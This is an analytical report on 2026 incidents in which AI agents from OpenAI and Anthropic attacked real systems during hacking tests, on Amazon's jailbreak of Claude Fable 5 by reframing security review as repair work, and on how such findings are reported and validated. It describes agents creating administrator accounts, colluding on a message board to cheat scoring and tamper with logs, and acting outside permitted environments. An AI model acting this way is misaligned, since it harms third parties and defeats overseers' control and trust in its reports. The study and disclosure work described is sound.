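Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, after finding transcripts that suggested internet access but before confirming any attack. It lost some testing time but removed the risk of another incident during the review. OpenAI had better evidence on 27 June and let its test continue.

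OpenAI also found that switching off access once was not enough. Early on 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 file stores the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running. A human tester can cause the same problem on a smaller scale by making a second account or sharing a password before the owner closes the first account.

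Anthropic has not said when the Mythos group's access ended, or whether it found other accounts with the same fault.

### Finding out what happened

Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was too generous to its models. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, arguing that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that Claude had written this in its reasoning.

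On 10 August Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress challenged this in a letter to Anthropic. They pointed out that the company's own research had found that models often leave the factors that drive their behavior out of their written reasoning. They asked whether Anthropic had run any tests that did not rely on what the models wrote.

Anthropic later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims. Its researchers had rerun the models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model that had stopped its attack in the original run continued it in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck. Anthropic now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards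 finishing the task and some of their behaviour as reckless.

Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, which also shows a drawback of publishing quickly. The company was right to want to disclose the incidents within days, but it could have described the events immediately and said that it did not yet know the cause.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice. They could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

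About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used the message board. Within four hours, they developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, including attempts to tamper with logs. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR's report noted otherwise.

The investigation was mostly limited to 7–13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that OpenAI had set this period. The missed warnings of late May and 27 June came before it, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the escalation failure.

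OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's own report showed little self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture. The criticism is fair, because the report covers the technical steps in great detail but contains very little about why the on-call staff let the test continue.

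Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation by METR. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees have for safety reviews. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet.

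When it does, readers may not see all the evidence. In a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and describes the kinds of material removed. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. An account of a security incident should contain fewer commercial secrets, but the incident's cause may lie in how Anthropic trains its models, which it has the same reason to protect.

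### Telling those affected

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Anthropic took from Friday to Monday to contact its three victims, and had not managed to reach one of them when it published. Even after three months, the weekend's delay mattered because the models had taken working credentials from some of these organisations, which could have changed them as soon as they knew.

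A company may have a legal duty to tell customers that someone has accessed their data, but it can't do so unless it knows about the access. After a test goes wrong, the company may depend entirely on the developer or evaluator to warn it. A spokesperson said that AISI had notified the people and platforms its agents affected. The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular did not say in its account whether anyone had notified the third parties affected by its tests.

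Evaluators also need to warn their other clients. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI of another case on 29 July, which was reasonably fast. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its case.

An evaluator that works for several developers may be the only party able to see that they all have the same problem. Irregular declined to tell reporters whether the fault had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Willison later noted that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during an Irregular test. Google said Gemini ended each intrusion after working out that the systems were real, so Claude's research model was not the only one to stop.

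### Telling the public

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's first announcement left out so much that executives at other AI companies demanded more details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. The company promised a technical report, overseen by a safety committee of its board, and published it five weeks after the first disclosure. The report's timeline is precise to the minute and includes several dates that are embarrassing for the company.

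Irregular gave a much weaker account, referring to "several" cases and "a handful" without giving a total. It also argued that the known disclosures were not separate incidents because they came from one test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not make several attacks a single incident. He added that outsiders could not check any of the account because it had no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes.

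Irregular may have been bound by confidentiality agreements with its customers, but it could have given a total without naming anyone. Readers would then have known whether to expect more cases. By comparison, AISI named the models, counted the incidents, reported when it detected them and committed to an independent review.

Meta said even less. It confirmed that its models had breached another organisation during Irregular's testing and promised a "full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

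**The letters from Congress.** Casar and the other members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 numbered questions and asked it to release the logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August, the members' deadline. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including one about how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment.

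Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. It could not, because there was a fourth, in transcripts that its first review had missed. The company later published its experiments and a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which gave him some of what he wanted. The questions came in a letter from members of Congress, not a subpoena, so Anthropic could choose which to answer.

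### Changing practice

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its models' reasoning in many more training runs and tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably true, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so they may work less well on a new kind of problem. OpenAI has also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checks its safeguards.

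Anthropic has added a deliberately faulty hacking exercise to its pre-release tests. It has no solution within the permitted scope, so the model has to give up or break the rules. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is much less often but still far too often to rely on the models' restraint.

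Irregular plans to use better tools for monitoring its logs and to allow for models misbehaving in its security planning, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The Record reported that Irregular also counts a large expansion of manual review among its main safeguards. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told the site that this sounded like something to solve before selling a testing service.

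Anthropic has announced no change specifically in response to the Mythos access, but it now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the evaluation incidents as a problem with the testing supply chain, and the Mythos case fits that description too. But a rule about how partners run tests would not necessarily stop a contract worker's login from giving access to the wrong model.

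### Which reporting laws apply?

**California.** SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell a state emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
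- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in: nobody was hurt, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is less certain, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. The state could have argued that agents that tampered with logs were deceiving their developer, though OpenAI could have replied that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer.

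SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the Mythos case, because the group used the model but is not known to have accessed its weights, and nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The version that legislators passed in 2025 listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a possible safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Mythos case might have met that test, because strangers were using a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. But later amendments brought the Act's definitions close to California's, so a developer would probably not have to report a similar case in 2027.

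**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code of practice, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights. The attacks on Hugging Face and on Irregular's unintended targets seem to qualify. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so slow detection would not itself break this rule. The duty is harder to apply to OpenAI's internal research model, because the Act covers models that companies put on the European market.

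Unauthorised use through a vendor is a borderline case under the code. The code's list of examples is not complete, so a regulator could call a shared login to a restricted model a serious breach. Anthropic would have a good reply, since no model was stolen and there was no attack or known harm. Even so, of the three sets of rules, the European one gives a regulator the best argument for requiring a report.

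It is not clear what the companies have privately reported to regulators. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face. Irregular and its customers have not said publicly whether they notified any regulator.

Laws that require a report only after serious harm don't cover most near misses, which let companies learn without such harm. METR has proposed that companies log all cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers, The Decoder reported. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new office in the Commerce Department, according to CFO Dive. How much the Act would add depends on whether it defines "critical" more broadly than California does.

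### What happens to the tester?

AI companies have published almost nothing about how they treat testers who go beyond their agreed scope. For example, no public information shows whether the Mythos contractor lost the account or the contract.

AI companies seem to have treated outside firms and institutes gently. Anthropic thanked Irregular and said it looked forward to more joint work. It called its approach blameless, meaning that it looks for faults in the process instead of a person to punish. This encourages people to admit mistakes. But Anthropic may also have been lenient because it was partly at fault and needs skilled evaluators. A contract worker who opens the wrong model is much easier to replace, and no large AI developer appears to have publicly promised such workers the same treatment.

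A developer could offer amnesty for prompt reporting, as American aviation does. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can normally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they send NASA a confidential report within 10 days and the breach involved no crime or accident. At Larkfield, the invented developer, a contract worker who opened the unlisted model L-5 by mistake could keep both the job and the account if they stopped and reported it within a day. Someone who had shared L-5 with friends for two weeks would not qualify. The safe harbours that companies offer to security researchers are similar, but they often exclude vendors' systems and don't cover the worker's next assignment.

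**Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An earlier draft included contractors, but the final law does not, so it probably doesn't cover a vendor's workers. California's general whistleblower law covers employees of any company, including a vendor, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of law, which an open login might not be.

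European protection is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It mainly protects people who report to their employer or a public authority, and protects those who go to the press only in limited circumstances.

These laws protect people for making a report, but don't excuse what they did beforehand. Bloomberg's source used Mythos for two weeks and told a journalist first, so would have had a weak claim even in Europe. A colleague who had noticed the same opening and told Anthropic at once would have had a much better case in Europe, but might still have had to rely on the vendor's goodwill in California.

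## When does a finding count as independent validation?

Whether a finding is good evidence is a separate question from whether the tester had legitimate access. People easily confuse the two, dismissing a result because of how the tester got it or excusing the tester because the result was interesting.

Suppose Pell Assessments tests Larkfield's model L-4 under a signed letter and announces only that the model is safe. Nobody can check that result, even though the test was authorized. A contract worker who uses the forbidden model L-5 breaks the rules, but may produce excellent evidence by saving every prompt and answer.

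As with Pell, other researchers have often been unable to check the results of authorised tests. In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues' *HELM Safety* noted that METR, Apollo Research and another firm had tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but that other researchers could not corroborate the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), then under an earlier name, had published results for five models without naming them.

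### The conditions

In independent validation, a competent party checks a claim and produces a result that the developer does not control and others can examine. Seven conditions follow from this definition.

The tester should write down the claim before testing it, because afterwards it is easy to find one that fits the result. The claim also determines how much evidence the tester needs. One success is enough to prove that an outsider can reach L-5. One harmful answer disproves the claim that L-5 never helps with cyberattacks, but no number of refusals can prove it. Even if L-5 refuses all 300 of 300 independent requests, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that L-5 helps attackers more than L-4 does, the tester needs to test both.

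**Independence.** The tester should be free of the developer's control and have little to gain from a particular answer. Complete independence is rare. The non-profit FAR.AI, for example, publishes a ranking of models' safeguards and also tests unreleased models for many of the companies it might rank. A finding can still be correct when the tester has such an interest, but the remaining conditions become more important.

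A tester has to be competent enough to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. A novice, for example, would struggle to tell a list of real software flaws from a list of false alarms.

The tester must have access to whatever the claim is about. Testers can learn little about the underlying model's abilities from a public chatbot's refusals, and they can't use a helpful-only model to check whether the public version's safeguards work.

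**A recorded method.** The record should include the model's version and settings, the prompts, the answers and the number of attempts.

Another competent party should be able to repeat the test. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the second tester should compare how often the behavior occurs, not look for an identical reply.

The tester should report failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose the AI system L-5 gives a harmful answer to one request in 100. A tester who sends 300 requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and publishing only the transcript of that answer would make a rare fault look common.

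FAR.AI's ranking meets several of these conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the team tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. The shared procedure makes these results far more informative than four separate accounts of jailbreaks.

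### What the Mythos group showed

The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission mostly had it do mundane tasks such as building simple websites. Those tasks didn't test any claim about the model's hacking ability, because a model could build a decent website whether or not it was good at hacking, and they are equally poor evidence that the model was safe.

By restricting Mythos, Anthropic had implied that it could keep other people out. A single unauthorised user getting in was enough to disprove that, and a reporter had also seen the access working.

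The two weeks of further use added little beyond evidence of how long Anthropic could fail to notice users who were avoiding attention. The finding is therefore a well-supported report of one access failure, but no published record shows how far the fault extended.

### Amazon's test of Fable 5

The Fable 5 case of June 2026 is different in almost every way. Nobody has accused the testers of using access they should not have had, but people still disagree about the testers' findings.

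Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day to selected partners only, used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

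Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read their paper and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

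Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result in slightly more worrying terms than Moussouris does. It says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris refers to scripts that check whether a repair has worked. The code and the scripts may well be the same thing, since one way to check a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

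### How the finding reached the government

Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as the norms of coordinated disclosure require. It then told the government, and accounts differ on how that happened.

According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to make the warning sound unplanned.

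Politico's source instead said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, as Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also asked for the tests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Answering a government's question is more ordinary than complaining unprompted about a business partner, so the difference matters for judging Amazon's conduct, but not for judging whether the researchers were right.

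There was then little time for checking. At 1 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring any foreign national from using them, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

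The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again.

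### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new, but never denied that it worked. On the day of the order, it said that the flaws found in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic later published a wider comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack.

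Moussouris reached a similar conclusion from the paper, judging that the researchers had shown ordinary defensive work, in which programmers find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. She is well qualified to judge this, since she co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities and set up bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon. However, Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, and she assessed it without repeating the experiment.

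She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and Techzine repeated the claim. But Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also described its contents to *The Wall Street Journal*. GeekWire quotes Morris as saying that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". So two specialists thought the finding was modest.

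More than 100 security experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They said other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results, CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so the letter is better evidence of what they knew about other models than of what Amazon had found.

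Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was about half right. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic's comparison is limited because it tested whether weaker models could match the results in Amazon's paper, which came from known or deliberately planted flaws. A harder target might have shown a larger difference between Fable and the others. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed a better experiment, using real, unrepaired code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it with Fable and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the weaker models.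 If the Fable user did no better, the technique would have given attackers no useful advantage on that code.

Nobody appears to have published results from such an experiment. The available evidence favours Anthropic's view of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it is weaker on how much more the same technique could have yielded.

### The government's reasons

Officials had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to the Politico story *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A senior official said the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, also quotes this remark from Politico.

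According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company had never refused a fix and that the first call had included no details.

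There was a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and Amazon was a credible source. If American researchers had needed only days to get past the safeguards, hostile governments might do the same. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access, although Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said officials had not raised it with the company.

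A 90-minute deadline left no time for anyone to repeat the test and compare the results with other models. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was open only to selected partners, so finding a way past Fable's safeguards provided no new information about Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release, so Amazon's finding may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

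Members of Congress asked what analysis lay behind the administration's restrictions on Anthropic. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) describes a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans who wanted to know whether Anthropic's models differed from their rivals. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

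Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has described their view accurately, CAISI, the institute Kessler relied on, did not consider the original safeguards weak. CAISI could settle this by publishing its results, but it does not appear to have done so.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic had also promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud services, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban*. Investors normally prefer to keep bad news about their investments quiet, so these ties make Amazon's warning more credible.

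Amazon also sells its own AI models and could gain customers if Anthropic's best models disappeared. But it supplies Claude to other businesses through its cloud service, so it might also want to protect itself from blame if somebody misused Fable. These interests favor different outcomes, and the public evidence does not show which mattered most to Jassy. A published paper would have made motive less important, because other people could have judged the work directly.

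The table applies the conditions to the Mythos group's discovery, Amazon's finding and Anthropic's reply.

| Condition | Mythos group: outsiders can get in | Amazon: users can get past Fable's safeguards | Anthropic: weaker models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | Only implied | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Not controlled by Anthropic | Mixed interests | No |
| Competence | Enough to get in | Yes | Yes |
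| Enough access | Yes, without permission | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded method | Documents and screenshots, mostly unpublished | In an unpublished paper | Public summary only |
| Repeatability | By Anthropic, if it kept the old permissions | By those who have the paper and the original safeguards | By those who have the paper |
| Full reporting | No | Unknown to the public | Names the models, but gives no success rates |

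None of the three is complete independent validation. Amazon's comes closest, but the paper is private and its readers interpret it differently, so it is a poor basis for a public decision.

### A scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

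A jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures:

- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

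Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today. The model would do the same thing, but attackers would gain much less from it because every scanner now detects the flaw.

In the scale's terms, the two sides disagreed about the capability gain in the Fable 5 case. If weaker models could do everything that Amazon's technique had unlocked, the gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. Fox Business reported instead that the technique had opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would have put the gain near the top. Finding out which description is true requires comparing what the technique unlocked with what weaker models can do, which is the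 comparison the scale uses to score capability gain.

It matters who scores the finding. The rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding later, but a developer can still end the exercise at the start by scoring the capability gain as zero. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, support the scale but object to companies grading themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), they argue that a company that boasts of surviving outside attacks has a reason to understate a successful one. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

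The think tank CNAS recommends in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before judging its severity. The paper's four measures of severity overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, as Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026).

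### The case for testing beyond scope

A developer that sets the scope can leave out the questions it least wants answered. The terms of METR's first investigation at OpenAI, for example, excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. A tester who ignores such a limit may obtain evidence that no authorised tester is allowed to collect.

This is a real advantage, but it applies to fewer claims than it may seem to. A tester who goes beyond the agreed scope can show that a system allows unauthorized access or that a model gave a particular answer. Measuring how often a model misbehaves, or finding out why, requires long use under controlled conditions. Finding out what happened in training requires records that a tester can rarely reach through an unauthorized login.

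Authorised testing can also produce results that are awkward for the developer. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own report on Fable 5, AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Amazon's discovery of gaps in the safeguards should therefore not have surprised anyone. Anthropic chose to publish AISI's result, but another developer might not have.

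Research on social media gives the argument better support. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser tool that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The researchers used the data to expose flaws in Facebook's public archive of political advertisements. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying the tool broke its rules on collecting data. If the researchers had waited for Facebook's permission, Facebook would probably not have told the public about those flaws.

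That example supports breaking restrictive terms of use to study a public product, but it gives much less support to using a model its owner never released. The volunteers shared what was already on their own screens, and the researchers could explain their method openly so others could check it. The closest equivalent in AI is an uninvited researcher who breaks a public chatbot's terms of use to test it.

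Defenders of such testing can also point out that developers sometimes ignore outside reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that its model had given guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because an acknowledgement could help a victim prove negligence.

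A company's silence is a good reason to take the finding to someone else, but it does not strengthen the evidence. Barton-Cooper already had his evidence when he wrote to xAI, and further use of the model would not have made the company answer.

### The case against

People who test without permission choose what to reveal, and they have reason to leave out anything that might get them prosecuted. The public knows what the Mythos group asked the model mainly because one member described it. Authorised evaluators can be selective too, especially when a developer reviews their reports before publication. But the evaluator and the developer usually both have records of an authorised test, which makes a dishonest account easier to expose. A developer's logs could also be used to check an unauthorised tester's account, if the developer let an outsider read them.

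A developer that learns of unintended access should close it, but doing so may make the tester's result impossible to repeat. This is a serious objection to relying on the original tester's word, though fixing a fault found in an authorised test creates the same difficulty. The public cannot repeat Amazon's test on today's Fable 5 because the new filter blocks the technique. CAISI could examine the safeguards from before and after the change because it had access to both. A developer can therefore preserve the evidence by keeping a copy of the old version.

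**Risk to third parties.** Permission does not guarantee safety, since the agents that attacked real companies in 2026 did so in authorised tests. But it does make it easier to respond when a test affects others. AISI could contact the people its agents had affected and ask GitHub to help clean up. A tester without permission might have to admit to an offence to warn a victim, and some would not give the warning.

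Developers may respond to trespass by trusting fewer outsiders, which would leave everyone with less access later. The Fable case shows how severe a loss of access can be, since defenders everywhere lost both models for over two weeks. thezvi pointed out that the export controls also shut out AISI, one of the main bodies that checks Anthropic's safeguards. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the think tank Institute for Progress, who warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government.

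But no one in that case had gone beyond what they were allowed to do. The loss came from how officials responded to a legitimate user's finding, so keeping every tester within scope would not have prevented it. Access also improved in some ways in the longer term. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that researchers can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may warn other developers. The pair attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical risks remains much more secretive.

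A company under pressure may become either more open or less open with external testers. Developers have an obvious reason to restrict testers who have misused an account, but there is little evidence yet on whether they also restrict honest ones.

### Turning a finding into validation

A finding made without permission can still be a useful lead. It can count as validation once an authorised party repeats the test under recorded conditions. Suppose a contract worker uses L-5 without permission and reports that it writes working attacks on software, although Larkfield has said it cannot. The worker hands over the prompts, answers, account name and times, and does not use L-5 again.

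A government institute or an independent firm then asks Larkfield for the same version of L-5, with the same safeguards. Before starting, the tester writes down the claim, the number of attempts and what will count as a success. It runs the tests in a closed environment, using new practice programs that no model could have seen in training. It also gives the same programs to L-4 and to other companies' public models.

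Suppose L-5 writes a working attack on 40 of 100 programs and L-4 on 38. Larkfield's statement was false, but the gap of two could easily be due to chance, so L-5 gives attackers little or nothing that L-4 does not. If L-4 succeeds on only five, the worker has identified a serious problem. Either way, the institute should publish the result, including the versions, the number of attempts and the success rates, but withhold any prompts and attacks that would be dangerous to share.

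The institute's result does not depend on the worker's honesty or motives. Larkfield can still discipline the worker for using L-5, and the institute can credit the worker with the lead without approving of how the worker got it.

Larkfield might refuse to cooperate, or might already have deleted the version in question. A coordinator could at least keep the report and record the refusal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a permanent clearing house for jailbreak reports that would grade them, warn every affected developer and help researchers publish after a fix. FLARE-AI, which researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, already provides part of this by sending reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. However, developers do not have to take part, and a coordinator cannot repeat a test without access to the model.

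An access fault is easier to validate than a dangerous ability. In the Mythos case, an outside auditor could create a test account with the contractor's old permissions and check which models it could reach, without prompting any of them. The auditor could then count how many of the vendor's other accounts had the same fault, which the group's two weeks of use could not have revealed.
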